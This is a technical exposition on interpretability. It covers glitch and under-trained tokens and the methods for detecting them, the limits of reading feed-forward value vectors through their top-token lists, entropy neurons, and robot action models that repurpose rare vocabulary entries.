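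Fragments of common words can also be under-trained. Chizhov and colleagues found *verride*, *perty* and *urrent* among the under-trained tokens, although *override*, *property* and *current* are common in code. The tokenizer almost always merges such a fragment into the full word before the network receives it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that these leftover fragments make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers, a figure obtained with a method called LiteToken. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) notes that their rarity also leads programs that trim vocabularies to remove them.

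Removing a fragment's merge rule can damage the words that depend on it. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted the rules that produced Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens. This repaired about 37% of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10% of the normal ones, so the overall failure rate rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, *Infrastructure* broke into three tokens because the tokenizer could no longer form *rastructure*.

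### Failing as input and failing as output

To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it from its input row and then give it a high logit, which depends on its unembedding row. If the model fails, either row could be the cause.

A token's input row can be well trained while its unembedding row looks unused, as with the start-of-document marker. Land and Bartolo observed this in AI21 Labs' Jamba model, which handles the marker normally as input but gives it an output probability of about one in 100 million.

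Such a marker isn't a glitch token, since it causes no strange behaviour. It would still mislead readers of a top-token list, because its unembedding row carries almost no information about how the marker functions in the text. For a model with separate input and unembedding matrices, the cosine distance from unused unembedding rows is therefore a more relevant warning sign than the length of the input row, which may give no warning.

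Failing a repetition test is not enough reason to dismiss a token. A fragment such as *ysics* can fail because it rarely stands alone, even though its vectors still reflect the word it belongs to. In a tied model, a fault in the input vector is harder to separate from one in the output vector because the same row serves as both.

### Later detectors and current models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a broader definition. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries in three vocabularies. Their detector, GlitchHunter, relies on glitch tokens having similar vectors. It links tokens to their near neighbours, finds dense groups and tests samples from them. In tests on eight open models,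 its precision reached 99.44%, but on average it found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens. It presumably tends to miss those outside the dense groups.

Two other detectors look at what happens when a token passes through the network. Zhang and Meng (2024), in *GlitchProber*, found that glitch tokens produce unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers, and they used these signals for detection. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, instead search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. They ask it to repeat token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction,

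H(t) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. To avoid calculating it for every token, they start from one token t₀ and estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

where e_t is the token's input vector. They test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continue from the one with the highest true entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found. A token that reliably produces the same wrong word, as *SolidGoldMagikarp* did, would have low entropy, so this search could reach it late.

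In the most recent counts, Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models with the three tasks used by Li and colleagues. They found failure rates of 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, 13.8% for Gemma 4 31B and 19.5% for an older Mistral model. On the repetition task alone, 6.8% of Qwen3.8's tokens failed, as did 8.3% of Gemma 4's and 7.9% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. They also cite user reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

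The two studies count failures differently, so these rates, though many times higher than Land and Bartolo's, don't show that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues count any answer that isn't an exact copy as a failure. Land and Bartolo require the token's probability to fall below 1%, and they usually test only 2% of the vocabulary, so their rate usually can't exceed 2%. Some of the new failures also reflect the model's limited ability. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 22,026 tokens, compared with 15,878 for the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary.

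The two repetition tests also require different outputs. Land and Bartolo measure the probability of the token itself, while the newer test accepts any tokens that spell the string. A model can therefore pass the newer test even if the token's own unembedding row is useless. The gap between the two measures is large for the start marker.

Tang and colleagues propose repairing glitch tokens by replacing each one in the prompt with other tokens that spell the same text, chosen by trial. Their program repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, which suggests that the damage often begins with the input row. The repair doesn't change any weights, so a vocabulary projection still uses the same poor unembedding rows.

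### Singular values of the output matrix

Miyashita examines the unembedding matrix directly, without running the model. The method, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as

W_U = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the space of hidden states, and S lists their strengths from largest to smallest. If a hidden state points exactly along the k-th direction, the k-th column of U gives every token's logit, up to a common factor. Listing the tokens with the highest entries in that column is therefore a vocabulary projection of the direction.

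In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction lists punctuation and short words such as *in* and *the*. Another lists words in capitals that are typical of technical specifications, such as *VALID* and *REQUIRED*. To find possible glitch tokens, Miyashita adds up each token's entries, weighted by strength:

score(i) = Σ_k S_k |U_ik|

and flags those more than two standard deviations below the average. This gave 9,819 candidates in GPT-OSS-120B, 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B and 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The candidates in GPT-OSS included reserved entries with no text and a cluster of Chinese lottery and gambling spam. In Gemma, the lowest scores belonged mainly to control characters and single letters or symbols, which Miyashita doesn't consider glitch tokens in the usual sense. There was no systematic test of how the models handle the candidates, so the counts are only lists of suspects.

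The same analysis also found tokens at the opposite extreme. In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens listed for the strongest direction and several others are English and French words with the long s of old printed books, a letter that looks like an f, as in *itfelf* and *Monfieur*. The rows for the top 20 tokens in one of these lists had an average cosine similarity of about 0.88. Miyashita concludes that old books were heavily represented in Gemma's training text and had a dominant effect on the matrix.

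The evidence also fits the opposite explanation, that the long-s tokens are under-trained. Land and Bartolo list long-s tokens among the under-trained tokens in Gemma, and training produces nearly parallel rows for tokens that hardly ever occur. The decomposition doesn't subtract the average row first, so a direction shared by many rare tokens can easily come out as the strongest. Old books may have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the network.

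If so, the glitch score can miss some under-trained tokens. The score multiplies the part of a row that lies along the strongest direction by the largest strength, so a long row that lies mostly along that direction gets a high score even if the token hardly ever occurred. Counts of these tokens in Gemma's training text would show which explanation is right, but Google has not published them.

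## Reading feed-forward value vectors from their top tokens

Researchers apply vocabulary projection to a model's weights as well as to its hidden states. Weights don't change with the input, so a weight vector's top-token list could describe part of the network for any text. Researchers usually project value vectors, each of which is the fixed vector that one feed-forward neuron adds to the residual stream. Human annotators find real patterns in many of these lists. But the ranking favours tokens whose unembedding rows have large norms, and it doesn't account for what later layers do with the vector.

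### A feed-forward block as a weighted sum

Each neuron i in a feed-forward block has two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i. The neuron takes the dot product of its key with the incoming hidden state x and passes the result through a nonlinear function f. This gives a single number, the activation m_i, which scales the value vector. The block's output is the sum over all its neurons:

FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i = Σ_i m_i v_i

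Some models also add constant bias vectors, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in the same sum.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this sum to interpret each value vector on its own. Suppose the model turned its hidden state into probabilities straight after neuron i had added its part. Leaving out normalisation, the neuron would change the logit of token w by m_i (u_w · v_i). That multiplies the token's probability by

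exp(m_i u_w · v_i)

before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The activation m_i depends on the text but is the same for every token. The score u_w · v_i differs between tokens but never changes with the text. As long as the activation is positive, one ranking of the vocabulary therefore serves for every input.

Leaving out normalisation changes the top tokens somewhat. When Geva and colleagues normalised GPT-2's value vectors before projecting them, roughly 23 of the top 30 tokens stayed the same on average.

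Training gives a reason to expect value vectors to line up with unembedding rows. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, traced how the gradient reaches the feed-forward weights. If t is the token that came next and η is the learning rate, the most direct part of the update to a value vector is

v_i ← v_i + η m_i (u_t − Σ_k p_k u_k)

An active neuron's value vector thus moves towards the correct token's row and away from the average of all rows weighted by the model's probabilities. The residual stream carries this signal back to every layer, where it combines with signals that pass through later blocks.

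In the same formula, an unused token's row contributes almost nothing to the update, because the token never comes next in the training text and its probability is tiny. If a value vector still gives the token a high score, that score is mostly a by-product of training on other tokens.

### What annotators found in the lists

Geva and colleagues studied the 12-layer version of GPT-2 and a 16-layer model they call WikiLM, whose vocabulary is 267,744 whole words from Wikipedia. They sampled ten value vectors per layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. They classed each pattern as semantic (mammals, for example), syntactic (past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM, as names.

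Some lists were easy to interpret. One GPT-2 vector had *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi* among its top tokens, and another had *which*, *whose*, *whom* and *wherein*. A WikiLM vector promoted adverbs such as *largely*, *rapidly* and *effectively*.

For comparison, the students also annotated the complete outputs of feed-forward blocks and random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real value vectors. The table gives the share of top-30 tokens that fitted a pattern. For value vectors and complete outputs, it leaves out patterns of punctuation and very common words such as *the*.

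| Projected vector | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vector | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vector | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete feed-forward output | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Value vectors did more than twice as well as random ones, so the projection recovers something the model learned in training. But people also find patterns in noise easily. When four of the 30 tokens were enough to count as a pattern, the students found one in about half of the random lists. In WikiLM, all of these patterns consisted of names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. Semantic patterns separate value vectors from random ones much better. In GPT-2, they covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors and 4% for random ones.

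Even so, most of the top tokens for GPT-2's value vectors fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the annotations underestimate how many patterns exist, because the students saw isolated words and word fragments, and some patterns require specialist knowledge. One WikiLM list was mostly words for positions and directions, such as *rear*, *aft* and *posterior*. It also included *hind*, but the dictionary note supplied with it described a spotted fish, and the annotator left *hind* out of the pattern.

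They also tested whether the lists predict what a vector does. They hand-picked ten value vectors whose lists contained words such as *safe*, *thank* and *peaceful*, and fixed the activations of those neurons at 3, a fairly high value. On prompts that tend to provoke abusive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead drew ten vectors at random from those whose lists were rated harmless by an automatic toxicity measure, the share fell only to 52.7%. The experiment supports reading a vector from its list when the list is coherent and made of ordinary English words, but few value vectors have lists as clear as the ten picked by hand.

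### What the ranking rewards

A token's score depends on the length of its row as well as on its direction:

u_w · v = |u_w| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the row and the value vector. The length of v is the same for every token and doesn't affect the ranking, but the length of the row does.

A random vector shows how strong this effect is. If its coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, each token's score also follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread proportional to the length of the token's row. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a token with a row of the usual length must score about 3.24 standard deviations above zero to enter the top 30, which happens in 0.06% of draws. For a token whose row is twice as long, the same score is only 1.62 standard deviations above zero, so the token enters the list in about 5.3% of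 draws, nearly 90 times as often. A token with a row half the usual length almost never enters the list. The calculation assumes that long rows are too rare to raise the cutoff.

Centring the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row doesn't help, because shifting all rows equally leaves the ranking unchanged, as with hidden states. The length that matters is therefore a row's distance from the average row, which centring doesn't change.

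Unused tokens also tend to appear in a list together. Their rows share a direction, and rows that are nearly parallel and equally long get nearly the same score from any vector. If one of them ranks highly, dozens of others may rank beside it. Many of these tokens are strings from source code or usernames from the same forum, so the list can look like a coherent concept and easily pass a four-token rule.

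Under-trained tokens don't have unusually long rows in every model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, met the problem in practice, however. Their method starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches nearby for directions that act strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. It measures this with kurtosis,

Kurt(z) = mean of ((z_w − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

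where z_w is the score of token w, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. In OLMo 2 it was near zero before training and rose sharply early on. Value vectors that earlier research had linked to single concepts also scored highly. The typical one ranked above 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and above 95% in OLMo 7B.

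But the search often settled on glitch tokens, whose rows Avrahamy and colleagues describe as extreme in length. A few very long rows produce high kurtosis just as a real concept does, so a sharply peaked list is not enough to show that a vector encodes a concept. They solved the problem by excluding, before the search began, the tokens that Land and Bartolo had identified.

They also tested a simpler method on Gemma 2. It takes the top tokens of the plain projection as one concept, masks them and repeats. A language model wrote texts to match each concept, and the researchers checked whether those texts activated the neuron. The simpler method did no better than chance, while their own did clearly better. This test used the vectors through which neurons respond to their input, not the value vectors, so it doesn't contradict the annotation results.

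The random vectors that Geva and colleagues used control for chance patterns, but not fully for the influence of unused rows. In a 768-dimensional space such as GPT-2's, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only about 4% of its length, while a value vector's component along the common direction may be much larger. A stricter control would give each random vector the same component along the common direction as a real value vector and randomise only the rest.

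### An example with dog, cat and an unused token

A toy model has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 1) for *dog*, (1, −1) for *cat* and (−2, 0.1) for an unused token. The average final hidden state is (3, 0), and training has pushed the unused token's row in the opposite direction. One neuron's value vector is (−1, 0.2).

| Token | Score from (−1, 0.2) | Score without the first coordinate, (0, 0.2) | Score with the sign reversed, (1, −0.2) |
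|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *cat* | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| unused | 2.02 | 0.02 | −2.02 |

The unused token leads the ordinary list by a wide margin, for reasons unrelated to its string. The value vector mainly moves the hidden state in the direction opposite to its average, and the unused row happens to point the same way. Centring can't change the order of the scores, and it hardly changes their values here because the average row is (0, 0.03). Dividing each score by the lengths of both vectors gives cosine similarities of −0.55 for *dog*, −0.83 for *cat* and 0.99 for the unused token, so the unused token still ranks first.

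The neuron's main effect on the prediction is to shift probability from *cat* to *dog*, which is quite different from what a reader would expect from the list. At the average hidden state (3, 0), and ignoring normalisation, *dog* and *cat* each have about 50% probability and the unused token has 0.006%. If the neuron fires with an activation of 1, the hidden state becomes (2, 0.2). *Dog* then rises to about 60% and *cat* falls to 40%. The unused token rises 20-fold to 0.12%, but still has practically no chance of appearing.

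Removing the first coordinate makes this shift visible, and *dog* now leads the list. In a real model the common direction is not a single coordinate, but a researcher can estimate it from the rows of known unused tokens, measured from the average row. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the corrected value vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) r

Masking, a simpler method, drops known under-trained tokens from the list and leaves the other scores unchanged. In this example, it also puts *dog* first. Masking works only for tokens already identified, while removing the direction also lowers the scores of rare tokens that no detector flagged. Neither method suits robot models that use rare tokens to represent movements, because those tokens may belong at the top of the list.

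A corrected list is also incomplete, since movement along the common direction may be part of what the neuron does. Geva and colleagues found value vectors in the upper layers of both GPT-2 and WikiLM that promote generally unlikely tokens, including rare ones. Another group, spread over all layers, promotes very common words. Together these groups made up 1.7% of the value vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM, but they accounted for the most extreme changes to the leading token's score. They were mostly active when the input had at most three tokens or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

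In the upper layers, the model's prediction is often already settled. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting unlikely tokens pass this prediction on without changing the top candidates. If so, the strings at the top of such a vector's list don't show what the vector does, but it is useful to notice that nearly all of them are rare.

### Negative activations

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones a neuron promotes most only when its activation is positive. A negative activation reverses the value vector's sign, so the lowest-scoring tokens get the largest boost. In the example, *cat* then ranks first with a score of 1.2, and the unused token ranks last. *Cat* still ranks first without the first coordinate.

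How often this happens depends on the activation function. WikiLM uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which allows small negative values, and Geva and colleagues sometimes found GPT-2 neurons with negative activations among the ten that contributed most to a layer's output.

Many newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, use gated feed-forward layers. Each of their neurons has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two numbers:

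m_i = σ(g_i · x) (k_i · x)

where g_i is the gate vector and σ is a nonlinear function. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, the gate's factor is mostly positive. The other factor can have either sign and has no lower limit, so a gated neuron can promote *dog* in one text and *cat* in another.

Attention blocks pose the same problem. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, drew the flow of information through GPT-2 for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". One of the most active vectors in an attention block's output matrix projected to tokens far from the right answer, *Tokyo*. Its coefficient was negative, so the block was suppressing those tokens.

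To interpret a value vector in a gated model, a researcher therefore needs the tokens at both ends of the ranking and the sign of the activation on real text. The skewness of the scores gives a partial hint. It measures whether the extreme scores are mostly positive or mostly negative, and Avrahamy and colleagues use it to separate directions that promote tokens from those that suppress them.

### Effects through later layers

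A value vector's top-token list shows only the vector's direct effect on the logits. Like the logit lens, it leaves out what later blocks add in response to the vector.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include the responses as well. For each later block k they calculate the Jacobian J_k, a matrix that describes how a small change in the block's input changes its output. They multiply the value vector by all of these matrices in turn before projecting it:

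scores = W_U (I + J_L) … (I + J_(l+1)) v

The identity matrix I represents the copy of the vector that passes a block unchanged. For simplicity, the version above has one factor per layer, but the method has separate factors for attention and feed-forward blocks. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route through the network. The ordinary projection, W_U v, keeps only the route that skips every block.

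Lee and colleagues applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders rather than to single neurons. Each feature has a vector that serves as a value vector. For one GPT-2 feature, the ordinary top-token list contained the code-like token *soDeliveryDate*, a row of eight ">" signs, *Haram*, *biologist* and *ecology*. With the later blocks included, the list became *forestry*, *deforestation*, *forests*, *WWF* and similar words.

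To test whether such lists match the model's behaviour, they fixed a feature's activation at several strengths while the model continued 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They then counted how many of the 25 tokens that had climbed furthest in the model's ranking were among the 25 on the list. In GPT-2, the ordinary projection's lists contained 12.6% of these tokens and Query Lens's contained 15.2%. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, they contained 6.1% and 10.6%.

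The improvement is real but small, and both methods miss most of the tokens that rise furthest. The test may be partly responsible, because a token already near the top of the ranking has little room to climb. The measure therefore favours tokens that started low, including some that remain very improbable.

The gain depends strongly on the layer. The next table shows results for 100 features from each of four of the 26 layers in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The middle column includes routes through at most one later block.

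| Layer | Ordinary projection | At most one later block | All later blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

In layer 7 the ordinary list is almost useless, because most of the feature's effect comes indirectly, through later blocks. In layer 22 it beats the more elaborate methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the Jacobians varying with the text, which adds noise to the full calculation. Near the output, there is little indirect effect to offset that noise.

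In the Query Lens experiments, the vectors most like ordinary value vectors came from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a feed-forward block using more specialised units. In three sizes of Qwen3, the ordinary projection found 1.3% to 6.1% of the promoted tokens, and Query Lens found 4.6% to 8.1%.

A language model also rated the lists from 0 to 10 for how well they fitted a single theme. Query Lens raised the average from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen3. These ratings are weaker evidence than the steering test, because the rating model was given only the strings, and under-trained tokens with similar strings could score well. Query Lens still ends by multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix, so an unused token with a long row in that matrix can reach the top of its lists too.

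A value vector's top tokens also don't show what activates the neuron, which can differ from what the neuron promotes. For each feature in GPT-2, Lee and colleagues collected the tokens in real text that activated it most. The ordinary list for the value vector covered only 11.7% of them, while a version of Query Lens that works back from the key to the input matrix covered 39.3%.

### Neurons that change confidence

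Some neurons have a large effect on the output without favouring any particular token. Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium that were active on almost every prompt. The neurons' value vectors had exceptionally large norms, but projecting them onto the vocabulary gave a distribution closer to uniform than usual. They suggested that these neurons add a kind of constant to the residual stream.

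In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how neurons of this type work in the last layer. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's prediction. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero at about the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions form what Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

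The neurons affect the output through the final normalisation step, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. A long vector in the null space increases that size without adding to any logit, so the division brings all the logits closer to zero. In the earlier vocabulary of *coffee*, *tractor* and *Tuesday*, the logits 2, 1 and −2 gave probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the extra length halves the logits, the probabilities become about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, which keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the prediction less confident.

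Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring how much the prediction loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor in the normalisation step held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed made the effect considerably smaller, in some cases a small fraction of its original size. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

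Projecting an entropy neuron still produces a list of top tokens, because some tokens must score highest even when all the scores are close to zero. Small scores are a warning sign in any layer. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, a forum post, gives an example whose top tokens were *úp*, *Sheets*, *aida*, *Wire* and *omb*, with nearly equal scores between 0.083 and 0.077. The strings have nothing obvious in common.

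Before interpreting the scores, Stolfo and colleagues therefore divide each one by the lengths of the row and the value vector and calculate the variance over the vocabulary. A long value vector with a very low variance probably works through normalisation, and its top tokens carry little information.

They also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall token distribution in text, which the model defaults to when it is uncertain. The top of such a neuron's list should contain very common words or very rare tokens, depending on the sign. A reader who finds *EndGlobalSection* at the top might conclude that the neuron relates to code, even though its effect on every token depends only on frequency. The rare-token vectors that Geva and colleagues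 found in upper layers may include neurons of this kind, but nobody seems to have compared the two sets.

Later research supports the account of entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalisation steps from GPT-2 Medium by fine-tuning, after which the three strongest entropy neurons were still present but had no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons do not explain why the two differ in confidence.

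Entropy neurons may do more than regulate confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), switching them off was more likely than switching off random neurons to change whether a model answered from the prompt or from what it had learned in training. Stolfo and colleagues had found that entropy neurons lower a model's confidence when it continues a repeated passage. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that they tested this only on exact repetitions, leaving open whether the same mechanism operates when a model has to weigh retrieved documents against its own knowledge.

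## Robot models that reuse rare tokens as movement commands

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place penguin in basket", and produces robot movements. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Many of these robot models output movements as tokens, and developers often reuse the vocabulary entries that the language model used least. The strings that vocabulary projection shows for the reused entries are therefore wrong, and the strings it shows for ordinary words may describe a vocabulary that the robot model no longer uses.

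### How a movement becomes a token

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two vision-language models into robot controllers. They expressed each command to the robot arm as eight numbers: a signal to end the task, three shifts in position, three rotations and how far the gripper is open. The last seven are continuous, so the researchers divided the range of each into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number. The paper's example command, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers instead of eight.

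One of the two models, PaLI-X, has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000. Bin 128 therefore uses the token *128*, whose string still correctly names the bin. The other model, PaLM-E, has no such tokens, so Brohan and colleagues overwrote its 256 least frequently used entries. The original strings of those entries are now unrelated to their function.

The open model OpenVLA takes the second approach with the vocabulary of Llama 2. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 entries for new uses, so the developers overwrote the last 256, which are also the least used. Their bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data, because a few extreme movements would otherwise make every bin too wide. For a movement a, the bin number is

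b = ⌊256 (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁)⌋

where q₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles and the brackets mean rounding down. Movements outside the range go into the first or last bin.

OpenVLA has no signal to end the task, so each command takes seven tokens. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) lists what they control: shifts in x, y and z, then roll, pitch and yaw, and finally the gripper. All seven positions use the same 256 tokens, but each position has its own range and unit. If the bins for x ran from −1.28 to 1.28 centimetres and those for roll from −12.8 to 12.8 degrees, the token for bin 178 would mean a shift of about half a centimetre in first position and a roll of about 5 degrees in fourth.

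Someone who projects a hidden state knows its position in the command and can look up the right dimension, but a value vector isn't tied to any one position. If bin 178 is at the top of a value vector's list, the neuron could shift the arm when active at one position and rotate it when active at another. Correcting the table of strings therefore solves only part of the problem, because no single label is right for all seven positions.

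The labels are even harder to assign in π0-FAST, a robot model that compresses its movements. *FAST* (2025) describes the method, which encodes a whole chunk of future movements at once. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, a chunk of ten time steps has 70 numbers. A cosine transform rewrites each dimension's ten values as a sum of slow and fast waves. The method rounds the strengths of these waves to integers, lists them with the slowest waves of all dimensions first, and uses byte-pair encoding to merge frequent sequences into single codes. One code can therefore cover several waves from different dimensions, and the movement it describes depends on the codes before it.

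Other developers add new tokens instead of reusing rare ones. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) added tokens such as *a0* to the vocabulary of PaliGemma, Google's vision-language model. These tokens never had another meaning, so their names are uninformative but not misleading.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, instead wrote movements as ordinary text, such as a list of distances in metres. For comparison, they trained a second version of their model in which ten unused entries in Gemma 3's vocabulary replaced the digits 0 to 9. Entry 6133 stands for 0 and entry 6142 for 9, while minus signs, decimal points and brackets keep their usual tokens. A filter that removes every token labelled "unused" from a top-token list would delete this version's digits.

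The text version and the unused-token version had the same training data and method. Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave far higher probabilities to movements written as text than to those written with arbitrary tokens. After fine-tuning, the two versions answered questions about pictures about equally well, but the unused-token version was worse at controlling the robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. The text version succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the unused-token version in 30%. Hancock and colleagues suspect that the unused-token version's knowledge of the world is poorly connected to its new action tokens. Unused tokens also slowed down a smaller Gemma 3 model on the logic problems in *To See the Unseen*.

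### What the top-token lists look like after robot training

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied the value-vector method of Geva and colleagues to robot models. They compared π0-FAST with PaliGemma, the 3-billion-parameter model it is built on. In each model, they drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers and checked whether at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They classed a pattern as non-semantic if a surface rule explained it, such as tokens starting with the same three letters, and as semantic otherwise.

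Both patterns overall and semantic patterns were about as common after robot training as before. For example, one vector in layer 15 of π0-FAST had *tough*, *strength*, *toughness* and *strongest* among its top tokens, and one in layer 18 had Spanish first names. However, a sample of 180 vectors per model can reveal only a large change. If about half the vectors show a pattern, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to ten percentage points.

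Häon and colleagues also counted how many of the value vectors' top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both π0-FAST and OpenVLA, action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer. OpenVLA's 256 action tokens are 0.8% of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, so even a few percent is several times what a random ranking would give. They conclude that the models refine their movements from the earliest layers onwards, rather than processing the task first and control afterwards.

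The counts are limited evidence that a neuron is linked to movement, because a token's rank also depends on its own row in the output matrix. OpenVLA's developers trained it for 27 passes over the robot data, with action tokens as the only targets. If this made the action tokens' rows longer or more alike, many of them could enter a list together even if the neuron had little to do with movement. Counting the same 256 entries in the original language model would give a baseline.

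The paper's best-known claim is that robot training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. Since the paper describes no separate test of rewiring, the figure seems to come from the share of action tokens in the neurons' token lists. But a neuron can strongly influence movement even if its list contains only English words.

Suppose a value vector's top-scoring token is *slow*, with a score of 10, while one action token scores 3 and another scores −3. When the model outputs a movement, words have almost no probability, so only the differences between action tokens matter. With an activation of 1, the neuron multiplies the odds of the first action token over the second by e⁶, or about 400. Another vector could give *slow* the same score and every action token a score of zero. It would have the same top token but no direct effect on the movement. A researcher has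 to rank the action tokens separately to tell the two vectors apart.

Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned for a particular robot on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. The tokens whose frequency in the lists changed most were almost all action tokens, and some became much more common while others became much rarer. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions appeared in the lists 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning.

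### Fragments and code names in the published lists

The paper prints dozens of top-token lists, and several include tokens that look under-trained. The table shows some of the tokens from five of these lists.

| Vector | Some of its top ten tokens | How Häon and colleagues classed or used it |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, layer 3 | *strick*, *campa*, *increa*, *accla*, *reluct* | No pattern |
| π0-FAST, layer 14 | *maneu*, *shenan*, *increa*, *accla*, *philanth* | No pattern |
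| PaliGemma, layer 6 | *EndGlobalSection*, *expandindo*, *SourceChecksum*, *nahilalakip* | Non-semantic pattern: names of variables |
| π0-FAST | *low*, *fillType*, *PerformLayout*, *WithIOException* | Steering towards "low" |
| π0-FAST | *slow*, *slowly* and four numbered action tokens | Steering towards "slow" |

The tokens in the first two rows are beginnings of English words such as *increase*, *acclaim* and *shenanigans*. They look like fragments left over from byte-pair encoding. PaliGemma's language model is the 2-billion-parameter version of the first Gemma, in which Land and Bartolo found an unusually large number of under-trained tokens. The fragments *increa* and *accla* also appear together in two models and at very different depths, which is expected if their vectors share the common direction. As the annotators said, these lists have no common meaning, but their tokens are probably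 all rare.

Rarity may also explain the third list better than its label does. *expandindo* and *nahilalakip* don't look like variable names, but they are unusual strings, like the code names around them. If the list reflects rarity, it counts as a pattern both before and after robot training without revealing anything about concepts. The semantic patterns are therefore the more meaningful part of the comparison. Measuring the distance between these tokens' rows and the rows of known unused tokens would show how many of the other patterns depend on rarity.

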